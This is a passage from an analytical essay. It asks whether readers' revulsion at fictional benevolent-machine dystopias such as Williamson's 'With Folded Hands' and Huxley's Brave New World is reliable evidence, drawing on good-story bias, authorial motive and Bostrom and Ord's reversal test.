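The obvious counterexample to the third step is Iain M. Banks's Culture series, which he published over 25 years without letting the Culture collapse. His essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) describes a loose federation that has lasted about nine thousand years, in an old galaxy with a long history of wars and empires and a few dozen major spacefaring civilizations. This setting gives Banks as many adversaries as he needs without any fault in the Culture itself.

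*Consider Phlebas* follows Horza, who fights for the Culture's enemies. According to Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011), his prejudices against the Culture and its machines gradually weaken until he realizes that he has been on the wrong side all along. In *The Player of Games*, a famous game player leaves a life of academic luxury to compete in a cruel foreign empire, where he serves the purposes of Special Circumstances, the Culture's dirty-tricks section. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that the Culture novels and *Star Trek* are probably the most successful utopian visions today, and that most of the action in both takes place among hostile civilizations.

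So a benevolent order can appear in fiction without failing, but mostly as a place that characters leave or come home to. Readers of Banks see a lot of war and espionage and little of ordinary life, which probably affects what they think of the Culture. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, finds dark places in it, and a reader who mainly meets a society's spies will find more of those than one who meets its ordinary citizens.

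### Which worlds reach the reader

Ross Lockhart's reading list in *Brave New Worlds*, an anthology of dystopian stories, has 153 notable dystopian works and 20 utopian ones. The compiler of such a list presumably looked harder for dystopias, but we would also expect this imbalance if stories need conflict. If writers thought up equal numbers of working and failing paradises, and publishers bought one in five of the failures and one in fifty of the successes, readers would read about ten failures for every success. The ratio would be the same whether real paradises nearly always failed or hardly ever did, because the writers had no real ones to consult.

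**Good-story bias** is the tendency to find a scenario likely because it makes a good story. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival. He reasoned that if films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate how likely good-story scenarios are, because those feel familiar. He had no experiment to support this supposition, but Williamson's account of his own methods fits it well. Williamson told McCaffery that a writer absorbed in a story may choose the least probable event over the most probable for the sake of surprise.

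Bostrom's remedy is to give more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones. He didn't think this correction favoured optimists. A film in which everyone suddenly dies without warning would be no fun to watch, so he thought that correcting for the bias might raise the total probability of disaster. A novel in which kind machines look after people well for centuries and little happens would be hard to sell. A novel in which they look after people slightly badly for centuries and nobody minds enough to object would be just as hard to sell. The correction should make readers doubt the uprising and the last-minute rescue, but they can't use it to decide which of the two dull futures to expect.

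### Whose viewpoint the reader gets

Because stories need conflict, writers choose worlds that provide it. This weakens forecasts based on the stories but barely affects the value judgment. The need for conflict also influences who tells the story, which does affect that judgment.

A plot needs a character who wants something they don't have, and in a contented society that character is a misfit. Williamson follows Underhill, whose business the humanoids ruin, when he could have followed the salesman who was delighted to stop working. Huxley's World State is full of cheerful people, but he gives much of *Brave New World* to a resentful one and to John, who grew up elsewhere. Relying on such characters is like judging a school by interviewing only the pupils who ran away. They may be right, but they would have been the unhappiest pupils at a good school too. A frightened and thwarted hero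 can make readers recoil even from a life that suits nearly everyone else, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

Williamson tried other viewpoints. He drafted *Rogue Star* (1969) entirely from the viewpoint of a sympathetic monster, but his co-author, Frederik Pohl, insisted on telling large parts of it from a human's. He also planned to end *The Humanoids* with the machines brainwashing everybody, as seen by people who now believed they were happy. He considered this a tragedy, but he found the ending he published ambiguous. He recalled reviews in about 50 newspapers, with no two reviewers interpreting the ending the same way. This disagreement is some evidence that much of the horror in the original novelette came from sharing Underhill's point of view, but only slight evidence, because the novel's subplot about psychic powers may also have confused readers.

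Giving the story to a contented character wouldn't automatically make it fairer. Many of the contented people in these stories have been through surgery or conditioning, which makes them less reliable witnesses than the rebels. For much of "The Machine Stops", Forster follows the young rebel's mother, who is devoted to the Machine and wants to return to her room. Readers recoil anyway, but Forster describes her so coldly that the story is hardly a fair test of contentment. A better comparison would be two versions of "With Folded Hands", one told by Underhill and one by the salesman a year later, still pleased and without having had surgery. If readers recoiled equally from both, Underhill's viewpoint could not be the cause.

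### Why good societies sound bad

Writers may also be unable to make lasting happiness attractive, whatever their plot or viewpoint. George Orwell argued something like this in "Can Socialists Be Happy?", published in *Tribune* under the name John Freeman (1943). He thought Dickens was almost unique among modern writers in portraying happiness convincingly, as when a poor family enjoys a roast goose. But he found the inhabitants of fictional perfect worlds joyless and usually somewhat repulsive. He concluded that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, except by contrast with effort or pain. In a passage quoted in *Fun theory*, he made the same complaint about the Christian Heaven, which he thought would attract nobody as writers usually portray it.

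Orwell's explanation could apply to descriptions of happiness or to happiness itself. If people merely can't describe happiness without contrast, readers will find every perfect society repulsive on the page, even one that would be wonderful to live in, so their distaste isn't evidence against such a society. But if people can't *be* happy without contrast, permanent comfort would stop satisfying them, and the distaste is well founded. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky accepts that someone who remembers starving will appreciate a loaf of bread more than someone who has only known cake. But he also mentions people born unable to feel pain, and says he has never heard that they find too little pleasure intolerable. This is weak evidence because he hadn't studied them, but it does concern real people rather than fictional ones.

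Karnofsky argues that descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. A lack of conflict explains only the dullness. They sound homogeneous because any specific picture of daily life will appeal to a minority and sound like enforced conformity to everyone else, and alien because people are uncomfortable with a world too different from their own. He suspects that a description of today's world would have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, even though it is probably much better than theirs.

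Karnofsky argues that utopias have worse problems than being poor entertainment. His example is an encyclopedia's summary of *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. The members work four hours a day, choose where they work, eat well, and spend the rest of their time on activities like music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky grants that each sentence of the summary sounds like an improvement on life today for most people, but he still pictures fake smiles, half-hearted tennis and a vague pressure not to complain.

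That passage contains no plot and no rebel, so the need for conflict can't have produced his unease directly. It doesn't mention fake smiles either. Karnofsky added those himself, perhaps because he has a sound idea of what such a community would be like, or perhaps because he picked them up from *Brave New World*, which he says the summary soon begins to resemble. Someone who has read enough stories about sinister paradises may expect every paradise to be sinister, and then the writers' need for conflict would affect even a reaction to a plain description.

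Karnofsky also surveyed several hundred people about short descriptions of utopias, some taken from existing books and some his own. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. The most popular one let people do anything they wanted so long as they didn't interfere with anyone else's life. A government-focused utopia scored very poorly, even though the respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. These results fit the suspicion that people recoil mainly from having no way out, but they don't strongly support it, because the most popular description also promised that everyone would feel happy and fulfilled and have strong friendships, and it left readers to imagine the details of daily life. Karnofsky sees this as a dilemma, since a utopia of abstract freedom is hard to picture and a vivid one starts to sound oppressive.

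### Dull to read and dull to live

Many people find their lives interesting even though a story about them would be dull. Yudkowsky asks his readers when assassins last shot at them, and whether their lives seem emptier without it. An evening with old friends can be enjoyable and still make a poor chapter in a novel. It is just as common for people to enjoy reading about events they would not want to live through, and few people who love the *Iliad* would like to have been at Troy.

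Readers are in a different position from residents. They care about a character's success only as much as the author can make them care in a few hours, and people often find others' good fortune tedious even when they don't tire of their own. Residents have to live with the arrangement for decades, after any pleasure in its novelty has gone. William James grew bored as a visitor to a real model community, but he did not live there.

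Before inferring that a life is dull to live because it is dull to read about, we would need evidence that the two go together in real lives. Researchers could ask people to keep diaries and record how bored they were, then ask strangers to rate how interesting the diaries were. The more bored people would need to have the duller diaries even among those who were safe and comfortable, because finding this pattern among prisoners would not show that it holds for comfortable lives. We would also need to rule out the writing as the cause of the dullness, by asking several good writers to describe the same life and finding that none of them could make it interesting.

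The reason readers lose interest would also matter. If they are bored because nothing in the life hurts, the person living it has no reason to share their complaint, but he may well share it if they are bored because nothing he does makes any difference.

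## What the authors wanted, and whether they are independent witnesses

The trouble in a plot can come from almost anything. Williamson, Forster and Huxley all chose comfort as the source, and each later explained why. Readers may recoil because an author who wanted that reaction was skilled at choosing what to show them.

### Where the humanoids came from

Williamson gave several accounts of "With Folded Hands". He told McCaffery that he wrote it when Americans had just begun to fear the atomic bomb, and that it came from a general feeling that technology built with the best intentions could end in disaster. The specific idea came from an abandoned fragment about an astronaut and a robot. Radiation, gravity and extreme temperatures didn't hurt the robot, and looking at the fragment made Williamson feel how inferior people are to machines in many ways. In 1983 he told Tibbetts, in *Wonder's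 Child*, that the humanoids were "a sort of metaphor for society". He thought society was limiting individual freedom more and more as technology came to drive society.

Williamson's most personal account goes back to a ranch in the Sierra Madre, in Mexico, where he spent his first three years. The house had curtains instead of a door, and his mother was afraid he would get lost, be kidnapped, or be caught by a mountain lion. Scorpions crawled on the mud floor, so his father built a crib, and his mother apparently kept him in it well after he needed to be out crawling. Williamson called it a psychological prison. He couldn't hate the people frustrating him, because he loved them. He told McCaffery that the experience left him with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection", which became the governing emotion of both the novelette and *The Humanoids*.

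Williamson's account may be true, but there are reasons for caution. He told the story after McCaffery had suggested that the novelette could be about a child rebelling against a protective mother, and he said he had noticed the connection only when he looked back much later. He had also spent two years in psychoanalysis and still considered himself a Freudian, so he could probably have found some childhood explanation for his fiction in any case. Few people remember much from before the age of three, so he probably got most of the details from his family.

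Williamson's editor, John W. Campbell, had no part in planning the novelette. According to Williamson, Campbell favoured fiction with a generally positive attitude to technology, but he liked this story and bought it. He had more influence on the sequel, *The Humanoids*. Campbell had become interested in experiments on psychic powers at Duke University, and he suggested that such powers should decide the ending. Williamson read a couple of books on the subject, was halfway persuaded for a few days, and wrote the ending that reviewers have read in different ways. Because that ending partly reflects Campbell's interest in psychic powers, it can't be taken purely as Williamson's considered opinion of life under machines.

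### Two replies to H. G. Wells

Forster and Huxley both opposed H. G. Wells, the English novelist who wrote *The Time Machine* and a series of books about how science and a capable elite might run the world well. In *The Machine Stops*, Kohn (1996) quotes Forster describing his story as "a counterblast to one of the heavens of H.G.Wells".

Critics disagree about which of Wells's heavens Forster meant. Glenn (2019), in *Best 1909 Adventures (7)*, names *When the Sleeper Wakes*, but its London is hardly a heaven, since it depends on the labour of a miserable underclass. Others name *A Modern Utopia*, whose citizens travel constantly, while Forster's hardly leave their rooms. Neither book describes a life much like the one under the Machine, so whatever Forster disliked in Wells, he invented most of what readers recoil from.

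Huxley told *The Paris Review*, in *The Art of Fiction No. 24, Aldous Huxley*, that *Brave New World* began as a parody of Wells's *Men Like Gods* and gradually got out of hand. In a letter he called it a revolt against "the horror of the Wellsian Utopia". But Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, shows that Huxley did not consistently object to rule by well-meaning experts. In essays from the same period, he supported eugenics and control by an elite, and he thought that dictatorship and scientific propaganda might be the only way to save civilization from anarchy. He worried instead about who would be in charge. Humanist rulers would use science to improve people and would leave them as much liberty as they could, while economist rulers would want the largest possible number of customers with the fewest possible tastes. The World State has economist rulers,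 and Farrell considers it at least as much Huxley's idea as Wells's. SF Encyclopedia's *Huxley, Aldous* makes a similar point about the Controller Mustapha Mond, who falls well short of the standards Wells set for his ruling elite, an elite that Huxley also wanted.

So when Huxley wrote Brave New World, the most famous novel about managed happiness, he could accept people being managed, but he couldn't stand vulgarity. Farrell describes his almost Swiftian revulsion at mass entertainment, which is plain throughout the book. The citizens play Electro-magnetic Golf and Centrifugal Bumble-puppy, and at one gathering they dance in a ring while drumming on each other's buttocks. Suppose they were still grown in bottles, conditioned and given soma, but spent their evenings playing string quartets. Readers who find this version less horrible were reacting partly to the citizens' bad taste, not only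 to their captivity.

In a 1946 foreword to *Brave New World* (1932), Huxley wrote that the novel's most serious defect was that John, the outsider called the Savage, has only two options, an insane life in Utopia or a primitive and hardly less abnormal one in an Indian village. He wrote that if he rewrote the book, he would add a community of exiles with a decentralized economy, cooperative politics, and science that adapts to people instead of the reverse. He also admitted that he had let the Savage talk more rationally than his upbringing would warrant, "for the sake . . . of dramatic effect". The first admission matters more, because a reader learns little about how the World State compares with a decent free society if the only alternative shown is ritual whipping in the desert.

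Huxley developed the idea of a third option in *Island*, the favourable utopia he published in 1962. In the Paris Review interview, given while he was still writing it, he called it "a kind of reverse *Brave New World*". He was having trouble with the plot, worried that his characters would become tiresome if they talked indefinitely, and feared that a realistic ending would have to be paradise lost. The islanders have no Controllers, so the book doesn't show a change of heart about managed contentment. Huxley had come to believe that people could live sanely, but he still disliked the World State, and in the foreword to *Brave New World* he feared it might arrive within a century.

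### The story's political admirers

The Libertarian Futurist Society explained its award to "With Folded Hands" in a press release, *Corcoran's The Powers of the Earth wins Prometheus Award for Best Novel* (2018). It traces the story to Williamson's lifelong distrust of intrusive paternalism and describes the humanoids as a threat to liberty and moral autonomy. The society's awards honour fiction that, among other things, exposes the abuses of government. At least at first, though, the humanoids operate as a business, opening a shop and signing contracts with people, rather than as a government.

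The society is less partisan than its name suggests. *40 Years of the Prometheus Award* (2019) points out that the society often honours writers well outside American libertarianism, such as Cory Doctorow and Ken MacLeod. Still, a prize for fiction about liberty will tend to go to stories that make losing liberty look terrible, so winning it is no evidence that losing liberty is terrible.

Williamson didn't hold orthodox libertarian views either. He told McCaffery that the West was in danger because it had exaggerated individual freedom, and that total freedom could be as destructive as total control. He contrasted the West with China, where he said children learned early to put the state or party first. He thought the Chinese approach seemed to work relatively well and would probably prevail in the future, which he regretted because he valued his own freedom.

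### From a motive to a bias

Dismissing the novelette because of the crib would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by where it came from rather than by the reasons for it. Even if Williamson's mother gave him a horror of protection, protection may still be horrible. This answers the objection but doesn't give anyone a reason to agree with him.

The evidence here is the reader's reaction, not Williamson's opinion. His motive can affect that reaction only through the words he chose, so readers would have recoiled just as much if he had written the same words purely for money.

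The more serious charge is that an author with a thesis picks the details that make readers accept it. Williamson nearly admits to this. He told McCaffery that he needed a theme before he had a story to express it, and that he would sometimes stop after a few pages or chapters to make sure the theme was getting "a clear and effective statement". In "With Folded Hands" almost every detail makes protection look worse. Williamson could have written humanoids that let people keep their razors, left Sledge's memory alone, or sometimes lost an argument and changed their minds.

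Huxley chose his details less one-sidedly. Farrell reports that Huxley revised the manuscript to make the malcontent Bernard Marx less sympathetic and the Savage more neurotic. Mond is intelligent and good-humoured. When the Savage complains that the World State's culture looks horrible beside Shakespeare, Mond agrees, and says that happiness always looks squalid next to the compensations people find for misery. Farrell considers their debate a standoff. If Huxley had only wanted readers to hate the World State, he would hardly have weakened its opponents and given its ruler such good lines. Even with some discount for details like the buttocks, readers' recoil from his novel is therefore somewhat better evidence than their recoil from Williamson's.

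Williamson's defenders can also reply that the childhood that gave him a motive gave him experience few of the story's critics have had, of pampered captivity or something close to it. People who loved him kept him in for his own safety, and he couldn't overrule them or climb out.

This is a good reply, but it supports less than it seems to. By his own account, the young Williamson was frustrated, so his case suggests that people can resent a loving keeper. It isn't direct evidence about the contented people whose lives provoke the dystopian intuition. It also isn't clear that the crib was a bad idea, since there really were scorpions on the floor. Williamson complained that his mother left him in it too long, which suggests that a shorter period would have been fine. And a child needs a crib only for a while, whereas the humanoids expect people to need them forever.

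Williamson's distrust may also have been too broad. McCaffery suggested that the humanoids could represent any protection that becomes constrictive, including a seat belt, and Williamson answered "Exactly". Seat belts save thousands of lives a year and barely inconvenience their wearers. A person who distrusts seat belts and humanoids for the same reason is reacting to protection in general, and will recoil from many things that help people. In the likelihood ratio, this raises the probability of recoiling when nothing is wrong.

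### Counting the witnesses

Several authors who recoil from comfortable captivity are much better evidence than one if they reached their views independently. But Forster and Huxley both wrote against Wells, and Williamson read most of Wells's science fiction early on and later wrote a doctoral dissertation about him.

The authors' testimony still has value even though they shared a target, because each made a separate judgment. But they were all judging the same thing, and readers who liked it seldom write books in response. Wells himself took the opposite view, as did Edward Bellamy, whose *Looking Backward* (1888) describes a comfortable and thoroughly organized Boston of the year 2000. It was one of the best-selling American novels of its century, and admirers founded clubs to bring its society about. Both men were arguing for a thesis too, but anyone counting the authors who recoiled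 should also count authors like them.

It also matters whether they copied one another. Huxley denied having read *We*, the Russian novelist Yevgeny Zamyatin's story of a regimented future state. Farrell finds some of the similarities eerily close, especially the compulsory exchange of sexual partners, but attributes much of what the books share to Wells. Unlike the others, Zamyatin could also draw on having lived through a revolution that disappointed him. Forster probably had little influence on later writers. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, critics mostly ignored "The Machine Stops" for much of the twentieth century, and one called it the longest and most tedious of Forster's stories.

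Williamson was closest to Asimov, whose robots he was answering. Stoddard notes that Campbell helped formulate the Three Laws of Robotics. Campbell also published Williamson's reply to them and suggested how its sequel should end. Having the same editor would matter more if Asimov and Williamson had agreed, but Campbell printed stories about both friendly and unbearable robots, so he evidently didn't demand a single answer. Forster, Huxley and Williamson also wrote for different markets. Forster published in a university review and Huxley wrote for literary readers, while Williamson told Tibbetts that the American pulps had aimed at a "not-very-literate", almost adolescent male audience.

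The three writers' backgrounds overlap more than their markets do. Huxley went to Eton and Oxford, and Forster went to Cambridge. Williamson was a farm boy who had six years of schooling before he sold his first story, so he is reasonably independent of the other two in class and education. But all three came from English-speaking countries where people admire those who run their own lives. If that admiration produced the recoil, comparing the three writers would not show it.

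Only Williamson's keepers are trying, in their obtuse way, to do people good. Forster's Machine has no evident wishes, and Huxley's Controllers care mainly about stability. The three authors count as perhaps two independent witnesses against comfort without freedom, and as close to one on the narrower question of life under a benevolent keeper.

Fiction from other cultures could help. In Japan, the most popular caretaking machine is probably Doraemon, the robot cat of a manga that began in 1969. He travels back from the twenty-second century to look after Nobita, a lazy and unlucky schoolboy, and generations of children have wished for a Doraemon of their own. But Doraemon doesn't confine Nobita, who ignores his advice, misuses his gadgets and suffers the consequences. In one well-known chapter Doraemon has to go home, and Nobita fights the local bully alone to show that he can manage without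 him. The series is good evidence that people can love a machine that takes care of them, but not that they could love one that held them captive.

Some Asian stories describe much the same dangers as the Western ones. In the "Future" volume of Osamu Tezuka's manga *Phoenix*, computers govern humanity's underground cities, and a disagreement between two of them ends in nuclear war. In "Taking Care of God", by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, two billion elderly aliens arrive on Earth begging for food. Their machines have looked after them for so long that nobody remembers how to repair the ships, a plot similar to Forster's. Tezuka and Liu both knew Western science fiction, though, so they are not fully independent witnesses either.

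A counterexample would be a story in which kind machines never let people refuse or leave, and readers in its home country consider this a happy ending. *Doraemon* isn't such a story, and we can't tell from a handful of famous titles whether any exist. Even a few popular examples would make it much more likely that the recoil is a local habit.

### Taking "With Folded Hands" apart

Although readers can't do much about Williamson's motives, they can undo his choices by removing the worst features of Two Rivers one at a time and asking after each step what is left to object to.

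The surgery is the obvious feature to remove first, but removing it alone would spoil the test, because Two Rivers would be full of miserable people and even a hedonist would condemn it. So suppose people come to like their new lives in the ordinary way, through good company, good food and time. Sledge keeps his memories, and Underhill no longer has to smile to avoid an operation. This removes the most frightening part of the story, but the humanoids still run everything and forbid almost everything.

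The next change to the story removes the deception. In the original, people sign before they discover that the humanoids will obey them far less than promised. In the revised version, a humanoid first explains that nobody in the house will ever be poor or in danger again, but that nobody will ever again drive a car or overrule a humanoid. Those who sign can't say they were cheated, but they might still regret it in ten years, and their children will never have signed anything.

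If we then remove the absurd bans, the humanoids become as sensible as the blogger at Schlock Value thought intelligent caretakers would be. People may shave, paint, play football and mend their own screen doors, and the machines forbid only a few things that kill a lot of people, such as driving. The blogger may have no complaint left. Two Rivers now resembles a pleasant retirement home with attentive staff. But the residents can't dismiss the staff, and if the humanoids decide next year that football is too dangerous, they can ban it. A reader who still recoils is objecting to the humanoids' power over the residents, even though they hardly use it.

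In a last variation, anyone may send the humanoids away, get their property back, or move to a town that has none. People are no longer captive, and their situation isn't far from life in Banks's Culture. This does very little for Underhill's business, because his customers still prefer humanoids to his clumsy androids and his salesman still doesn't want to come back to work. Underhill can mend the screen door himself, but a humanoid would have done it better before he got home. If this version still disturbs a reader, it is probably because nobody needs Underhill to do anything, since the cause can't be confinement.

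The order in which we remove the story's disturbing features matters. Suppose we first let people leave and change nothing else. The soft plastic toys then become an eccentric rule in a place where nobody has to live, like silence in a monastery, and people who feel cheated can take back their property and go. This change seems to remove more of the horror than dropping the bans or the deception would, because people who can leave can escape both. This is a guess about how readers would respond, and those who know the original will still picture small black machines at the door. A better test would give the different versions to people who have never read Williamson.

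Being free to leave does little good if the humanoids can still perform the surgery. They could operate on Underhill the day before he planned to leave, and he would then sincerely prefer to stay. *Brave New World* has this problem on a larger scale. Mond sends Bernard and his friend Helmholtz to islands where other people too individual for the World State live. He calls this a reward and lets Helmholtz choose his climate. Misfits therefore have a fairly attractive way out, yet most readers still recoil from the World State. They may be thinking of the citizens who have been conditioned never to want to leave.

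## Status quo bias and the reversal test

Readers of "With Folded Hands" open their own doors, buy their own razors and make bad decisions without supervision. Someone who has lived that way for decades might recoil from Two Rivers, the humanoids' town, just because it is unfamiliar. That would be **status quo bias**, an unjustified preference for how things are now because they are that way. If this bias explains the whole reaction, readers would have recoiled whether or not life in the town was bad.

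*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) collects evidence that the bias is common. In one survey, electricity customers in California chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers were getting. Among those other customers, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the first group's more reliable service. The two groups are unlikely to have differed that much in how they felt about power cuts.

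Liking what one already has isn't always a mistake. In another experiment, students received either a mug or a bar of chocolate at random, and about 90% declined to swap. They may have grown fond of what they were given. But someone who judges that a whole way of life is bad for people is claiming more than a fondness for their own.

### Asking about the opposite change

Bostrom and Ord developed their test for a debate about human intelligence. Suppose a safe and affordable genetic treatment could make everyone cleverer. Some people expect the results to be bad overall, because cleverer people might get bored more quickly or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less clever instead. Hardly anyone thinks so, which commits the critics to the view that human intelligence happens to be at a level where a small change in either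 direction would make things worse.

The **reversal test** applies to any quantity that can go up or down. When people oppose a change in one direction, we ask whether the opposite change would be better. If they oppose that too, they need to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, because few of the values a quantity can take are local optima, where any small change makes things worse.

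An objector can pass the reversal test by welcoming the opposite change. The political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to children they didn't design. He also seems to think parents already control their children too much, so he isn't defending the current level of control. An objector can also pass by giving a good reason to keep things as they are. For example, if a treatment made everyone four inches taller, people would have to alter clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit.

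In a report with a foreword by Leon Kass, who defended repugnance as a moral guide, an American bioethics council came close to applying the reversal test to its own view of life extension. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and wondered whether people had already lengthened life too much. It then said that it didn't want shorter lives and didn't consider the present lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that it dropped the subject there, when it should have argued for its position.

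### More care and less care

In Williamson's story, the quantity to test is the share of a person's risks and decisions that machines handle. That share is already above zero, because smoke alarms, pacemakers, automatic brakes and spam filters handle things that people would otherwise have to watch for themselves. A reader who doesn't want machines to look after people any more than they do today, but who wouldn't give up the smoke alarm either, has to explain why today's share is the best one.

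The best share would lie somewhere between none and all because the first few protections prevent the worst accidents and do little harm, while each further one prevents less and takes away more of what a person could have done for herself. Parents would be dreadful if they never protected a toddler, or if they still cut up their daughter's food when she was thirty. Good parents hold a four-year-old's hand near traffic and let her cross the road alone a few years later. A reader can therefore accept smoke alarms and reject the humanoids without inconsistency.

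It would be much more surprising if the best share were exactly today's. If every whole percentage from 0 to 100 were equally likely, the chance that the best share lies within five points of the present one would be about 11%. A reader in 1947, before home smoke alarms and pacemakers, might have felt just as sure that the share at that time was right.

A decent reply is that people arrived at the present share by trying many devices, keeping the useful ones and throwing out the ones that nagged them, so it may be fairly close to the best one. But it would be the best share only for the machines people have tried. Underhill's androids cleared away dinner before anyone had eaten, so a sensible household would have given them very little to do. The same household might hand over much more to a machine that never made such mistakes. The reply therefore gives us some reason to expect the best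 share to rise as the carers improve.

Bostrom and Ord consider several other reasons for keeping the status quo. One is that evolution may already have found the best level of a trait, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. They note that this argument fails when circumstances change. A sweet tooth helped people when calories were scarce but harms them now that sweets are plentiful. A strong wish to control one's own risks might similarly stop being useful, and become a nuisance, once a reliable protector exists. But if the wish is innate, people who can't satisfy it will be unhappy, and a beneficent carer would have to count that unhappiness as a harm.

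Some changes would be improvements but cost too much to make, which may be why the United States hasn't gone metric. Underhill's ruined business is a cost of this sort. It is a real loss to him, but people born in Two Rivers ten years later won't miss selling androids. Other changes might alter people so much that the original people wouldn't benefit. Sledge after his operation may be an example. Bostrom and Ord answer this worry by observing that growing up changes children enormously, and nobody thinks it is bad for them. The comparison doesn't do much to defend the humanoids, since growing up is largely a matter of taking over decisions that somebody else used to make.

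The remaining reason is risk, and it is stronger for machine care than for intelligence. Bostrom and Ord are right that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, because a change can also turn out better than expected. But the risk depends heavily on whether people can undo the change. Suppose a new level of care has a 70% chance of making life better by 10 units a year and a 30% chance of making it worse by 30 units a year, over 30 years. If people can cancel after one bad year, the expected gain is 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 30 = 201 units. If they can never cancel, it is 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 900 = −60 units. Someone could therefore accept care they can cancel and refuse the same care if it is permanent, without any status quo bias.

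Bostrom and Ord also concede in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best value. The range between our lives and life in Two Rivers is very wide, so a reader may fail the test on whether machines should do slightly more for us and still be right about the humanoids.

### An illness and a recovery

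Because people can answer the reversal test in so many ways, Bostrom and Ord devised a second version, the **double reversal test**. It uses a story in which a natural threat arrives and later goes away. Their story appears below beside an invented one about machine care.

| Stage | Bostrom and Ord's case | A parallel case for machine care |
|---|---|---|
| A threat arrives | A chemical that nobody can remove from the water causes mild brain damage | An illness leaves most adults slightly worse at judging risks |
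| People respond | A gene therapy permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage | Machines take over enough driving, medication and paperwork to bring accidents and debts back to their old level |
| The threat goes away | The chemical disappears, and people begin to grow cleverer than they were originally | People's judgment recovers and, with the machines still running, they are safer than they were originally |
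| The choice | Should people poison the water to stay as they are? | Should people dismantle the machines? |

Nearly everyone would accept the therapy and think it absurd to poison the water again once it cleared. But leaving the water clean produces the same outcome as giving the therapy to a healthy population, which many of the same people would have opposed. Bostrom and Ord explain the mismatch by separating two meanings of "status quo": the present level of intelligence, and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. People who reject the therapy in ordinary times are attached to the present level. Once the poison fades, they can keep that level only by doing something drastic, and they find they don't care about it that much.

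In the parallel case, a reader who would leave the machines running would struggle to justify refusing to install them in a healthy town. They would have to explain why the machines are good for people who have recently been ill and bad for people who haven't, when both groups are healthy.

Many readers would still dismantle the machines, and they needn't be biased. When a patient recovers from delirium, doctors expect the relatives who have been making his decisions to stop, even if they have been deciding rather well. The illness in the invented case caused accidents and debts, and it also left people less able to run their own affairs. The machines repaired the accidents and debts but worked around the lost ability. Once people recover, they can be given back control of their own affairs, whereas people in the poisoned town would get nothing back by staying slightly brain-damaged.

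The answer probably depends on whether people imagine machines that anyone can switch off. People who dislike such machines can stop using them, so there is little reason to dismantle them. But if nobody can switch the machines off, many readers would want to get rid of them while they still had the chance, even if that meant more accidents.

The philosopher Christian Weidemann objected in 2009 that the double test can obscure the most important practical question, which is how the costs of a change compare with its benefits. The machine case supports his objection, because by the time the illness passes, people have already paid for the machines and got used to them. They might sensibly keep machines that it would have been a mistake to build for a healthy town, just as someone might keep an inherited piano they would never have bought. Bostrom and Ord thought that getting used to a change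 was unlikely to matter much in their own case, but it matters more here because people who have relied on machines for years may have lost the skills to manage without them.

### The view from inside

We can also reverse the question and ask whether people who already live in a kept society would want to move to ours. The philosophers Felipe De Brigard and Dan Weijers have used this approach to find signs of status quo bias in people's responses to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank.

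Suppose a woman born in a gentler Two Rivers, without surgery or soft plastic toys, were offered a move to our world. She would learn that our roads kill more than a million people a year, that doctors often find cancers too late, and that most adults spend much of their waking lives on work they wouldn't do unpaid. In return, she could drive a car, which she would probably see roughly as we see duelling.

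If we would refuse to move there and she would refuse to move here, at least one of us is probably misjudging which life is better. Both refusals are therefore weaker evidence than they feel.

But her keepers may have shaped her preferences. If the humanoids brought up every child to love being looked after, residents would refuse to leave whether or not their lives were good, so their refusal would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Critics of our own society can rightly reply that parents, schools and employers have shaped us too, and that many of them taught us to admire self-reliance. But the people who shape us disagree with one another, and most of us can read about other ways of living and meet people who prefer them. A single keeper who runs every school and writes every children's story can produce much more uniform opinions, and can choose them to suit itself.

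A resident who wanted to leave would therefore be a much better witness than one who wanted to stay, because she would have reached her view despite her upbringing. For the same reason, a reader who has learned all his life to prize independence is a much better witness if he decides, on reflection, that he would rather live in Two Rivers.

### Visitors from earlier centuries

Like Karnofsky, Yudkowsky thought our world would frighten people from earlier centuries, and in "Eutopia is Scary" (2009) he expected parts of a much better future to frighten us too. A farmer from 1700 might admire our food and medicine but be appalled that many of us pay strangers to look after our parents, don't know our neighbours and would be helpless within weeks if the shops closed.

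We have records of how people reacted to some smaller novelties. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the example of coffee, which people first regarded as an unacceptable drug and some countries banned. If people regularly recoil from unfamiliar things that later prove harmless, then their recoil from something new is weaker evidence that it is harmful.

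Our own lives are a problematic example of something that turned out fine, because the people who consider modern life fine are used to it, and status quo bias could be behind that judgment too. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. The tribe could never have foreseen music, humour or poetry, and Bostrom and Ord take it as obvious that its members would have gained a great deal. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) grants that they would have lived longer but sees no good reason to think they would have been happier, since people in some pre-industrial societies appear to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones.

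We can partly avoid the difficulty by judging our world by the visitor's own standards. A farmer who had buried three of his children would agree that it is an enormous improvement that parents now expect all their children to grow up. If he rejected the whole modern world because it was strange, he would be making a mistake he could recognize. He might still be right about what we do with our parents. Similarly, a reader could be wrong to think Two Rivers is worse than our world overall, but right that something in it is bad.

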